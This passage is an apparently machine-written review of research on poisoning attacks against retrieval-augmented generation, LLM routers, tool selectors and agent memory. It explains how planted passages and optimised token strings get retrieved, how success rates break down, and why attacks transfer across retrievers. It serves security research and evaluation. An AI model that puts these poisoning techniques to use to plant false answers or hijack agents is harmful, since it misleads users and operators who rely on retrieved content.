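# Attacks on LLM retrieval and orchestration: why they transfer between models and configurations, and what their reported success rates mean

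## What is being attacked, and what is measured?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents. On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training. A RAG system first searches a document collection for passages that look relevant to the question, then gives the model those passages along with the question. Companies use RAG to build chatbots that answer from an internal wiki, and search engines use it to write summaries above their links. It is popular because editing a document costs far less than retraining a model. This convenience also helps attackers, because anyone who can add text to the collection may be able to get it to the model without changing the model or the user's question.

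*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers 135 works on the security of these systems. In 42 of the 64 works that mainly study an attack, the attacker plants content before any retrieval happens. Papers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack reached its goal, and rates above 90% are not unusual. Whether an attack would succeed as often on a different system depends on which parts the two systems have and which of those parts the attack had to get past.

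### One question through the pipeline

A stock example in this literature is the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, the system's operator collects documents and cuts them into chunks, often of about 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the system stores the embeddings in an index. Texts about similar things should have similar embeddings.

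When the question arrives, the retriever encodes it too and compares it with the stored chunks. Each chunk T gets a score S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The k chunks with the highest scores go forward. Researchers typically set k to five or ten. (Some retrievers do without embeddings and score chunks by the words they share with the question. BM25 is the standard one.)

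Many deployed systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the shortlist. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test pipeline for *Can It Reach the Generator?* in which the retriever passes ten documents to a language-model reranker, and only the top five reach the generator, the model that writes the answer. The generator's prompt contains standing instructions, the remaining passages and the question. If all goes well, one of those passages names Sam Altman, and the generator gives his name in its answer.

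The retriever measures how closely a passage resembles the question and cannot check whether it is true. The generator can compare passages, but only the handful retrieved from millions. A planted passage therefore has to resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved and then influence the generator's answer.

### Orchestration

Many systems add more components to this linear sequence. Orchestration is the general term for the software and models that decide which model, tool, agent or search handles a request.

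The simplest case is a query router. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a small scoring function estimates each query's complexity. Queries that score below a threshold τ go to a cheap, weak model, and the rest go to an expensive, strong one. The operator tunes τ so that only a chosen fraction of queries goes to the strong model.

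A tool selector chooses which tool an agent uses for a task. Agents are language models that act through external programs, and each tool comes with a short description of what it does, written by whoever publishes it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection in two steps. A retriever first picks the k tool descriptions closest to the task, and a language model then chooses one tool from that shortlist. This process has the same structure as the RAG pipeline, with tool descriptions in place of passages.

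Agents also change how retrieval works. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compares the plain pipeline with three alternatives. In an agent loop, the model decides when to search, how to reword the search and when to stop. In a multi-agent debate, each of ten retrieved passages goes to a separate agent, the agents argue over several rounds, and an aggregator writes the final answer. In a recursive design, the model receives a much larger body of text, typically around 2,600 passages, and writes code to filter and compare them. Whether the poisoned passage was retrieved is clear in the plain pipeline, but less clear when an agent searches several times. Korn chose to count only the agent's first search, and to count the passage as retrieved in the recursive design if it appears anywhere in the large context.

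### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines three goals. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker wants the system to refuse questions it could otherwise have answered, with a reply such as "I don't know". In the trigger-based version, the attacker wants a refusal only when the user's question contains a certain word or phrase, such as a company's name.

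Another goal is to hijack the system's actions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests tool misuse, phishing messages that spread from agent to agent, and code execution. Such attacks usually use indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads during a task. A passage that falsely names Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO is different because it contains only a claim, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it.

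*RerouteGuard* (2026) distinguishes two goals of attacks on routers. Cost escalation pushes queries to the expensive model, and quality hijacking pushes them to the weak one. Shafran and colleagues add that ordinary users have a motive when an application charges less per query than the strong model costs, since a user who can force the strong model gets a response that costs more than they paid. These attacks put the manipulated text in the query, whereas corpus poisoning puts it in the corpus and the person who typed the query is usually not the attacker.

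Attacks also differ in which questions they aim to affect. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which steer chosen questions toward chosen responses, from untargeted attacks, which make a system less reliable overall. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between attackers who know the exact queries beforehand and attackers who want to affect future queries they have not seen, or records they have yet to discover. Of the 64 attack papers they surveyed, 31 fall in the second group.

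The standard terms for an attacker's level of knowledge vary in meaning between papers. A white-box attacker can inspect the parameters of the component under attack, while a black-box attacker cannot. A surrogate is a model the attacker can inspect or query, used to prepare an attack on another model that is out of reach. Yin and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who repeatedly query the target system and refine their text based on its outputs, but the black-box attacker of Shafran and colleagues sends nothing to the target router before the attack and works entirely from a surrogate router. Shi and colleagues call their version of the latter case "no-box" and prepare the attack on a complete shadow pipeline, including a retriever and a language model. Two papers that both report black-box results may therefore have given their attackers very different amounts of help.

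The label may also not show whether the attacker knows the target query. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 10 of the 13 attacks assume that the attacker does. The other three, all trigger attacks, don't require the query but do require access to the retriever's parameters.

### PoisonedRAG

Much of the later work builds on *PoisonedRAG* or uses it as a comparison. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG, and the USENIX Security Symposium published the paper in August 2025. They tested the attack on PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. These models are all several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but the paper's framing of the problem is less dated.

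Their attacker cannot read the document collection or query the language model, but can add N passages for each target question, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages before someone copies them into a corpus. The attacker also has the retriever's parameters in the white-box setting, but in the black-box setting has neither the parameters nor any way to query the retriever.

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the target answer when given the passage (the generation condition). A passage can meet one condition and fail the other. A copy of the question would rank highly but wouldn't supply the target answer, while a well-written falsehood might never be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

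To see whether both parts matter, they also planted each part alone, and they tried several older attacks. Some results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, with PaLM 2 as the generator and five texts planted per question:

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's share of the five retrieved texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
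| Both parts (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |
| Text optimised against a language model, ignoring the retriever | 0% | 2% |

The headline figure of 97% comes from a collection with 2,681,468 clean passages. The retrieval part is not always needed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the false statement alone filled 99% of the retrieved slots, and the attack succeeded every time.

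Retrieving five planted passages from among 2.68 million texts is less remarkable than it looks, because the retriever does the searching and selects passages that closely resemble the question. What the generator saw matters more. The system retrieved five texts, and on average 4.8 of them were the attacker's. The model's standing instructions told it to answer from the context, so a model that reads five passages agreeing on Tim Cook and answers "Tim Cook" has done roughly what its operator asked. Korn similarly objects that a context dominated by the attacker does not test whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence.

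The appendix to *PoisonedRAG* reports a fairer test, which fixes how many of the five retrieved texts are poisoned and measures the success rate at each level. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. A 48% success rate from one poisoned text is still alarming, but it is a different finding from a 97% success rate, and many organisations have more reason to expect an attacker who can plant only one text.

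The failures also fit the two conditions. In some, clean passages were in the top five and the model answered from those. In others, the planted passage mentioned the correct answer while denying it, and the model gave that answer.

### The success rate and its parts

In its basic form, an ASR is a plain average. An attacker chooses M questions Q₁ … Q_M and a target answer Rᵢ for each one. Then

ASR = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[answer to Qᵢ is Rᵢ],

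where the bracketed term is 1 if the system's answer matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. In *PoisonedRAG* M was 100, so one question moves the rate by a full point. Whether an answer "is" the target needs a rule, and Zou and colleagues checked whether the target answer appeared as a string inside the response.

One number of this kind mixes the two conditions together. The first and last rows of the table have nearly the same ASR for opposite reasons: one attack always reached the generator and had nothing to tell it, and the other never reached it. Splitting the rate makes the difference visible:

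ASR = P(retrieved) × P(target answer | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(target answer | not retrieved).

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the retrieval hit rate, the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage is among the k retrieved passages. It is multiplied by a conditional ASR, computed only on those questions. The second half of the formula covers coincidental successes, where the system gives the attacker's answer without the attacker's help, either because the model was wrong anyway or because the scoring rule matched the target string by accident.

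Korn provides figures for this calculation. In one condition, he planted a single, naturally written false passage for each of 921 questions, without optimizing it for the retriever, and ran the plain pipeline with k = 10 and GPT-5-mini as the generator. The retriever returned the passage for about 61.5% of questions, and in those cases the system gave the target answer 52.1% of the time. The product of these rates is 32.0%, while the overall ASR was 32.8%. The remaining 0.8 points must come from the 38.5% of questions where the retriever did not return the passage, which implies that the target answer appeared by coincidence in about 2% of them. This estimate is rough because the hit rate is rounded, but it agrees with the last row of the table, where none of the attacker's texts reached the generator and the target answer still appeared 2% of the time.

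For factual questions where the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, the second half of the formula is small, so a published ASR is close to the product of the first two factors. This may not hold for other attack goals. If a system already refuses a tenth of ordinary questions, a denial-of-service attack would have a measured ASR of 10% even if it had no effect.

The conditional factor also depends heavily on how many of the k passages are the attacker's, as the experiment with one to five poisoned texts demonstrates. The word "retrieved" doesn't specify that number. When an attacker plants several passages, a more exact version of the first half multiplies the probability that exactly j poisoned passages are retrieved by the probability of the target answer given j, then sums these products over j from 1 to k. The 97% for *PoisonedRAG* comes almost entirely from the terms with the largest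 values of j.

Longer pipelines need more factors. Yin and colleagues track three events for each attacked document: it survives retrieval, it survives reranking into the generator's input, and it appears in the final answer. An attack succeeds only if all three happen. They contrast this end-to-end test with the frozen-context protocol, common in earlier work on manipulating product recommendations, in which the experimenter places the attacked document straight into the generator's input. A rate measured that way estimates only the conditional factor, the chance that the document appears in the answer once it has reached the generator, but is reported as the success rate of the whole attack. It also misses the possibility that the edit that sways the generator may change where the document ranks.

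The same chain appears in work on agents with persistent memory, where the attacker wants the agent to store a false memory and act on it later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calculates the end-to-end rate by multiplying the injection, retrieval and usage rates, each conditional on the steps before it. If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the attack works 51% of the time, but a paper that measures only the last step would report 80%.

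### Three kinds of transfer

An attack transfers when it works on a model or configuration other than the one it was built on, and the decomposition helps show what has to carry over. Moving the attack to a system with a different retriever can lower P(retrieved), but P(target answer | retrieved) will stay about the same if the other retrieved passages are similar to those in the original system. Changing the language model doesn't affect retrieval but can lower P(target answer | retrieved). *PoisonedRAG*'s headline result is of this second kind, since Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the surrogate to write and check their false statements and then attacked PaLM 2.

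Transfer to another configuration or architecture is harder to reason about, because the change can affect both whether a poisoned passage is retrieved and whether the model follows it. A larger k may make the passage more likely to be retrieved but also surround it with more clean ones. An agent that writes its own search queries may never issue the one the attacker prepared for, or may find the poisoned passage and then search for confirmation. Zou and colleagues tested their black-box passages on such an agent, built on the ReAct framework, which alternates between reasoning and searching. The ASR dropped from 97% to 72% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 58% on HotpotQA. They report only the agent's overall rate, so it is unclear whether the agent missed the passages or retrieved them but did not follow them.

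## Why does a passage built for one retriever reach others?

Attackers often don't know which retriever their target uses, and changing the retriever changes P(retrieved), the first factor in the decomposition. Some planted passages are retrieved almost as often after the change, while others drop from reaching 69% of questions to 5%. The difference depends mostly on why the first retriever picked the passage.

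### What retrievers learn

Developers train dense retrievers, the kind that compare embeddings, by contrast. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, describe this for Contriever, an open retriever that appears in much of this literature: the training pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. For a question Q with one matching passage T⁺ and m other passages T₁ … Tₘ, the usual loss (leaving out a scaling constant) is

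L = −log [ exp S(Q, T⁺) / ( exp S(Q, T⁺) + Σⱼ exp S(Q, Tⱼ) ) ],

where S is the similarity score that later ranks the chunks. The loss shrinks as the matching passage's score rises above the others.

This formula doesn't define what counts as an answer. Passages that answer a question tend to share its subject and much of its wording, so training rewards an encoder for detecting both. A text that repeats the question matches its subject and wording more closely than most real answers do. Training can do little to correct this reliance on subject and wording, because ordinary collections contain few passages that repeat a question without answering it.

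*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) gives an example with the retriever E5 and the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name". The query has a similarity of 1 with itself. The best real passage, which correctly names the horse as Topper, scores 0.905, and the next two score 0.889. A planted passage only has to beat the kth best clean passage to enter the top k, so here any text scoring 0.89 would have made the top three.

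### Copying the question

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether copying the query into a passage is enough to get it retrieved, using 12 retrievers and about 50 queries. Each planted passage opened with a toxic statement unrelated to the query. On its own, that statement never reached the top ten on any of the retrievers. When they filled the rest of the passage with copies of the query, the passage reached the top ten for 31% of queries on ANCE, the lowest rate, and 100% on Qwen3-Embedding, the highest. The rate was above half on seven of the 12. Newer retrievers built on large language models were no safer, since Qwen3-Embedding is one of them and the rate on another, Stella, was 80%.

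No one tuned these passages to any retriever, so they had nothing retriever-specific to carry over. Each one also opened with an off-topic statement, a handicap most poisoned passages don't have. A typical poisoned passage makes a false claim about what the user asked, which was enough for *PoisonedRAG* on HotpotQA even without a copy of the question.

*Joint-GCG* tests transfer between two retrievers, Contriever and BGE, on 100 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries. For each question, Wang and colleagues planted one passage containing the question, a false statement and a short string of tokens. They optimised the string against a retriever and a language model together. Passages built for BGE reached Contriever's top five for 96% of questions with one language model in the optimisation and 100% with another. Passages built for Contriever reached BGE's top five for 87% and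 80% of questions, respectively. Wang and colleagues take the strong transfer from BGE to Contriever as a sign that "some learned adversarial features are robust across retriever architectures".

The paper's own baseline suggests that most of this reach comes from plain question matching. Without any optimised string, the same passages already reached Contriever's top five for 98% of questions, so tuning them on BGE added nothing measurable. Some of the benefit of optimisation did carry over from Contriever to BGE, the weaker direction. Unoptimised passages reached BGE's top five for 70% of questions. Tuning them on Contriever raised that by 10 to 17 points, perhaps a third to a little over half of the 29 points gained by tuning them on BGE itself.

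A passage that copies the target question transfers well between retrievers, but the attacker needs to know the question. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an adapted version of PoisonedRAG that copies questions users might ask instead of the ones they do ask. This put a planted passage in Contriever's top five for 83% of questions on HotpotQA but only 6% on Natural Questions, a gap the paper attributes to HotpotQA's questions resembling one another. Rewording the target questions also weakened attacks in *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where four earlier attacks lost 40–50% of their success.

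### Strings optimised against one model

An attacker who wants one passage to be retrieved for many unknown questions can search for a string of tokens that the retriever scores highly. The search uses the retriever's gradients to estimate how the score would change if one token replaced another. The resulting string usually reads as nonsense.

A passage built for one retriever works very well against that retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE method put its passage in first place for every known query on all nine retrievers in their main experiment. They also gave the attacker a sample of queries about a topic, such as Harry Potter, and tested on different queries about the same topic. Ten GASLITE passages in a collection of 8.8 million reached the top ten for 61% of the unseen queries on average, compared with 1% for ten passages stuffed with copies of the sample queries.

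Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the passages they had built for each retriever against all the others. Transfer was generally limited and occurred mostly between related retrievers. Passages transferred between Contriever and a version of it trained further on MS MARCO, between two retrievers built on the same base model (MPNet), and between E5 and Arctic, whose developers started from E5. Passages transferred less when the target queries were more varied.

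*POISONCRAFT* shows how much less effective planted passages can become when they move to another retriever. The attacker wants a chatbot to recommend a fraudulent website whatever the user asks, so each passage combines an instruction, some common words and an optimised string. With Contriever retrieving five passages, the attack reached 38% of Natural Questions queries with the string and none without it, while removing the common words lowered the rate by only three points. For the transfer test, Shao and colleagues counted a hit if any planted passage appeared among the top 50, a generous depth. Strings built on Contriever hit 69% of queries on Contriever itself, 5% on another open retriever called SimCSE, and 3–5% on three embedding models from OpenAI. Strings built on SimCSE hit 42% of queries on SimCSE itself, 21% on Contriever and 5–6% on the OpenAI models.

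This attack transfers better than an older method, as Shao and colleagues say, but their attacker plants about 13,400 passages, or 0.5% of the collection. A random draw of 50 passages would include at least one planted passage about 22% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), which is more often than the OpenAI retrievers returned one.

There are good reasons to expect a string optimised for one retriever to fail on others. A gradient search will exploit any quirk of the model that raises the score, and nothing in the search favours quirks that other models share. Tokenisation can also make a string fail. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an older string-building method often failed even on its own target, mainly because the finished text split into different tokens from the ones the search had optimised. A retriever with a different tokeniser would presumably split the text differently again.

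However, one string that GASLITE built for the Hopalong Cassidy query contains several of the query's own words, scattered among unrelated ones. Those words should also raise the passage's score on other retrievers, so some of the transfer credited to optimisation may come from the search putting the question's words into the passage.

### A fluent passage on six retrievers

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests an attack that falls between copied questions and nonsense strings. The attack starts from a genuine passage that Contriever already ranks first for the question. It swaps some words, keeping the text readable and its similarity to the question high, then adds a sentence containing the target answer. Qian planted one such passage for each of 3,452 questions in a collection of 361,000, then rebuilt the index with five other retrievers without changing the planted text. Llama-2-7B-Chat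 is an old language model, but it was used throughout, so the comparison between retrievers is still useful. The last column divides the success rate by the hit rate.

| Retriever | Hit rate (top ten) | ASR (string match) | ASR ÷ hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (source) | 84.6% | 68.9% | 81% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 55.4% | 76% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 50.2% | 75% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 49.6% | 77% |
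| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 47.1% | 77% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 43.8% | 77% |

The ratio of ASR to hit rate is a rough estimate of P(target answer | retrieved). It changes little when the retriever changes, while the hit rate falls by 12 to 27 points. Across the five new retrievers, the hit rate averages 64.7% and the ASR averages 49.2%. If the ratio had stayed at 81%, the ASR would have been about 52.7%, so the lower hit rate accounts for about 16 of the 20 points of ASR lost by changing retriever.

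The ratio is only approximate, because some successes may occur without retrieval. Such successes looked rare in *PoisonedRAG* but may be much more common here. Qian also planted the edited passages without the sentence that states the target answer, and a GPT-4 judge still counted 21.3% of the responses as successes. That baseline is strangely high and hard to reconcile with Qian's finding that passages with the target answer but without the word swaps scored only 14.7%. The judge measures success differently from the string matching in the table, so neither percentage can simply be subtracted from the table's figures.

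The hit rate also counts the top ten passages, but in Qian's standard set-up the language model receives only five. Contriever put the planted passage in its top five for 76.8% of questions, which would make the ratio about 90%. If a passage slips from third place to eighth on a new retriever, it still counts as a hit, although the language model never receives it. Part of the small fall in the ratio could therefore also be a retrieval loss, which would strengthen the conclusion.

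It is harder to say how much of the transfer comes from the word swaps. They matter a lot on Contriever, where adding the false sentence to the original passage without them gave a hit rate of only 38.2%. All five other retrievers returned the finished passage more often than that, but without the matching no-swap figure for DPR or Cohere's model, we can't separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of the passage being on topic. Being on topic clearly helps. When Qian started from a random passage on the right subject instead of the top-ranked one, the hit rate on Contriever fell by about 6 points. It fell by 22 points when the starting passage was a random one on any subject.

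### Relevance, ancestry and geometry

Researchers have offered several explanations for transfer, some much better supported than others. Plain relevance is the best tested, because it's the only one that anyone has checked by adding and removing the supposed cause. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this with copied queries on 12 retrievers, and Qian did it with the starting passage on one. Relevance can explain why copied questions and on-topic falsehoods transfer, but it doesn't explain as easily why a mostly meaningless string works on both Arctic and E5.

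Common ancestry explains that case better. In all three pairings that Ben-Tov and Sharif name, both retrievers started from the same weights. The Contriever pair is close to a natural experiment because it is the same model before and after further training on MS MARCO, and strings transferred between the two versions. The two MPNet retrievers even score passages differently, one by cosine similarity and the other by dot product.

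Shared training data alone looks like a weaker explanation. E5, ANCE and GTR-T5 were all trained on MS MARCO, yet none of the named pairings includes two of them. This evidence is observational, and retrievers that share a base usually share other things too. To separate the effects of data, training objective and starting weights, a study would have to train retrievers that differ in exactly one of these and measure transfer between them, which none of these studies did.

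Qian's explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact. Qian credits DPR's high hit rate to an architecture like Contriever's, and ColBERTv2's lower one to "late interaction", which compares texts token by token instead of using one embedding for each. But BGE-base also uses one embedding per text, and its hit rate was more than five points below DPR's. Cohere's model was harder to reach than ColBERTv2. The table has only one retriever of most types, so it's easy to find an explanation for any ordering.

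The remaining explanation is that many retrievers bunch their embeddings together, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts look fairly similar. If a retriever spread its embeddings evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, a common size, two random texts would typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√768, or 0.04. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among retrievers that use cosine similarity, the more bunched ones tended to be easier to attack. Their intuition is that when the queries on a topic are crowded into a narrow region, one well-placed passage can be close to many of them.

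In Ben-Tov and Sharif's data, the average similarity between a query and an unrelated toxic statement was 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on a retriever called MiniLM. A single optimised passage about a topic reached the top ten for 43% of unseen queries on E5 and 12% on MiniLM. Arctic partly breaks this pattern of higher similarity going with a higher hit rate, at least by this crude measure, with a similarity of 0.17 and a hit rate of 51%. Five cosine retrievers are also very few for establishing a correlation. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the link a hypothesis and leave the question of cause to future work.

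Even if they are right, this kind of geometry mostly explains why some retrievers are easy to attack, not why passages transfer between them. To transfer, a passage must land near the question in two different embedding spaces, and two equally bunched spaces could still put the same string in unrelated places.

Transfer may be lopsided because some retrievers are easier to attack than others. *Joint-GCG* reports that passages transferred more easily from BGE to Contriever than the other way round, and *POISONCRAFT* reports that strings transferred from SimCSE to Contriever four times as well as in reverse. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Contriever abnormally vulnerable. A single optimised passage per topic reached its top ten for almost every unseen query. A high hit rate on Contriever is therefore weak evidence that an attack transfers, because Contriever also retrieves so much other planted text.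 Success on a retriever that rejects most planted text would be stronger evidence.

### Building against several retrievers at once

If an attack fails on other models because it exploits one model's quirks, an attacker can build it against several models and keep only what works on all of them. In *Confundo*, Hu and colleagues took this approach when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write false passages of at most 40 tokens. They rewarded it for passages that scored well on average across three surrogate retrievers (MiniLM, Contriever and a small version of BGE). They also rewarded passages that were fluent, led to the target answer, and kept working when the question was reworded.

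Hu and colleagues then compared this ensemble with versions trained on only one of the three surrogates. The six target systems used the three surrogates, E5, BM25 and an open-source engine that combines several search methods. Training on one surrogate mainly raised the ASR on systems that used that retriever. Training on all three raised it on all six systems, and the ensemble's passages had near-perfect retrieval rates on each. This is the most direct test of the idea that the choice of surrogate limits transfer, because only the surrogates changed.

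*Confundo*'s passages succeed on BM25, but the reward used to train them includes BM25's own word-frequency formula alongside the three embedding models. The passages were in effect trained for BM25, even though it is not listed as a surrogate. Their success there is therefore little evidence that optimising against embeddings alone would carry over to word matching.

That leaves E5 as the clearest test of an unseen embedding model. Its embeddings are among the more tightly bunched in Ben-Tov and Sharif's data, and it is a compact encoder of the same general type as the surrogates. The ensemble's advantage could come from producing more general text, or from a greater chance of including a model that resembles the target. The commercial models on which *POISONCRAFT*'s strings failed would have been a harder test.

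Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the retrieval terms, the planted passage still reached the retriever's results for 66% of questions, compared with 100% for the full method. A fluent false answer is therefore often retrieved without any tuning for retrieval, much as the unoptimised passages in *Joint-GCG* were. Removing the reward for producing the target answer instead cut the retrieval rate to 5%, even though the retrieval terms were still in place. A passage trained to state an answer to the question has to stay on the subject, which may explain much of why it is retrieved.

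## Does an attack survive a different corpus, chunking or reranker?

To reach the top k, a planted passage has to outscore all but a few of the clean ones, so its chances depend on what else is in the collection. Attackers often can't see the collection, and they may not know how the operator splits documents into chunks or whether a reranker reorders the retrieved passages. Some of these settings hardly matter, but others can cut the same attack's success rate from 62% to 3% with the same retriever and language model.

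### Adding correct passages

Those two figures come from Zhang and colleagues' RAG Security Bench, which runs 13 attacks and seven defences through one standard pipeline. Contriever retrieves five passages by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o-mini both generates the answer and checks whether it matches the attacker's target. Attacks with the same goal use the same 100 target questions per dataset. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions for which the system did not give the target answer before the attack, which should remove most coincidental successes from the ASR.

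To test the effect of the corpus, the researchers made two larger versions of each of their five datasets. The medium version adds five passages per target question, and the large version adds 30. GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages to support the correct answer, and the researchers put a copy of the question at the start of each one. On Natural Questions, this added 500 or 3,000 passages to a collection of 2.68 million, an increase of 0.02% or 0.11%.

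The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions and, in brackets, the attacker's share of the five retrieved passages. CorruptRAG's passages present the correct answer as outdated. The AS variant uses a fixed template, and the AK variant uses a language model's rewrite of that template.

| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
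| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% (75%) | 3% (6%) | 2% (2%) |

(The benchmark reports retrieval as an F1 score. This equals the attacker's share of places when the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, and the near-perfect scores on HotpotQA are possible only in that case.)

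The extra passages compete with the planted ones for the k places, and those that get in give the language model evidence against the false answer. The figures allow a rough separation of these effects. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's planted passages still filled 48% of the places. If the extra passages had only taken places, the attack would still have succeeded on about 30% of questions (0.48 × 62%) in roughly the worst case for the attacker, where planted passages filled all five places for 48% of questions and none for the rest. Spreading them out would have suited the attacker better, since Zou and colleagues found that one poisoned text in five was often enough. The measured rate was 11%, so much of the loss must come from the correct passages that the model read.

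CorruptRAG-AS mostly failed at retrieval, because its passages lost nearly all their places in the results. CorruptRAG-AK held slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG on the medium expansion but succeeded more than four times as often, so some false passages are much more likely than others to change the model's answer when contradicting evidence is present.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding correct passages is a simple defence. It probably does help, but the size of the effect may not carry over to real collections. Each added passage opens with the target question, a technique the attack also uses, and few collections contain 30 passages that each repeat the user's exact words. An operator would also have to guess which questions need protecting. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most target questions retrieved only one passage supporting the correct answer. Many company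 wikis are probably similar, with a single page on the refund policy and no other page to contradict a forged one.

Testing only on the original corpus can also hide differences between retrievers. On that corpus, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded 90% of the time with Contriever and 99% with both ANCE and the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. On the medium expansion, the rates were 15% with Contriever, 13% with ANCE and 66% with the fine-tuned version.

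### Size and subject

The size of a collection seems to matter much less than the number of passages that compete directly with the planted one. Qian's fluent passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions in the original collection of 361,000 passages, and for 74.2% in a sampled test designed to represent 21 million. By contrast, 500 well-aimed passages halved PoisonedRAG's share of places in the retrieved results. The two attacks and measures differ, but the contrast is plausible because most of the added passages in the larger collection have nothing to do with any given question.

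Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, test their attack on very small collections and warn that the results don't represent retrieval from the full ones. They plant one document per question and report success rates of 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. Their Natural Questions index held only 115–127 clean passages, all relevant to one of the 100 test questions, alongside the 100 planted documents. The HotpotQA index held 200 clean passages and the MS MARCO index 9,139. In the Natural Questions index, a typical question has one or two clean passages on its subject and one planted document, so the planted document is almost certain to be retrieved. The ASR reported there is therefore close to a conditional ASR, usually measured with a correct passage also present.

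Size can also change how the system searches. Large systems often use an approximate method called HNSW, which follows links between neighbouring embeddings instead of comparing the question with every passage. It can miss passages that an exact search would find. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) notes that earlier attack evaluations did not match practical deployments in this respect.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, asks whether the subject of a corpus matters. The attack plants two documents, an innocuous-looking one and one containing harmful instructions. It counts as an overall success only if both reach the top k for the target query and the documents stay hidden otherwise, appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries. Thornton ran nine attempts on each of two corpora, using the top ten results:

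| Corpus | Both documents retrieved | Stayed hidden | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange (67,941 documents) | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| FEVER, general Wikipedia articles (96,561 documents) | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

A follow-up with 25 attacks on a 2,000-document sample of FEVER gave the same pattern, and Thornton concludes that the general corpus is a defence. That conclusion holds only if the planted documents must stay hidden. General Wikipedia articles contain little about bypassing authentication, so the planted documents were among the best matches for almost any security question, including harmless ones. An attacker who doesn't mind being conspicuous would find FEVER the easier target. Without the requirement to stay hidden, the results agree with the benchmark's, because planted text reaches the top k more easily when the corpus contains less about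 its subject.

Thornton also tried the attack on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Attack documents prepared for other corpora failed in all three scenarios, while documents tuned to the vendor system's embedding model ranked first or second in all three. This is weak evidence about the effect of the corpus, because the test had only three scenarios and also used a different embedding model. The failures may just be another case of optimised text not transferring between retrievers.

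### Retrieving more passages

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, can dilute planted text but may not protect a system, because it never removes a planted passage that was already in the results and may let in one that ranked just below the cutoff. If an attacker plants N passages for a question, they can make up at most N/k of the results, so five planted passages can fill every place at k = 5 but only a quarter of the places at k = 20.

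Whether retrieving more passages weakens an attack depends on what the extra passages contain. On the original Natural Questions corpus, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed highly effective at every k they tried, because the added passages were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded versions, a larger k brought in more planted passages but also many correct ones, and most attacks did not become more effective. The exceptions were the two CorruptRAG variants, which became more effective at larger k on the medium expansion.

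*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two language models. The questions came from 100 pairs of similar questions in HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The retrievers were BM25, a dense BGE model, and a graph-based retriever that follows connections between related documents.

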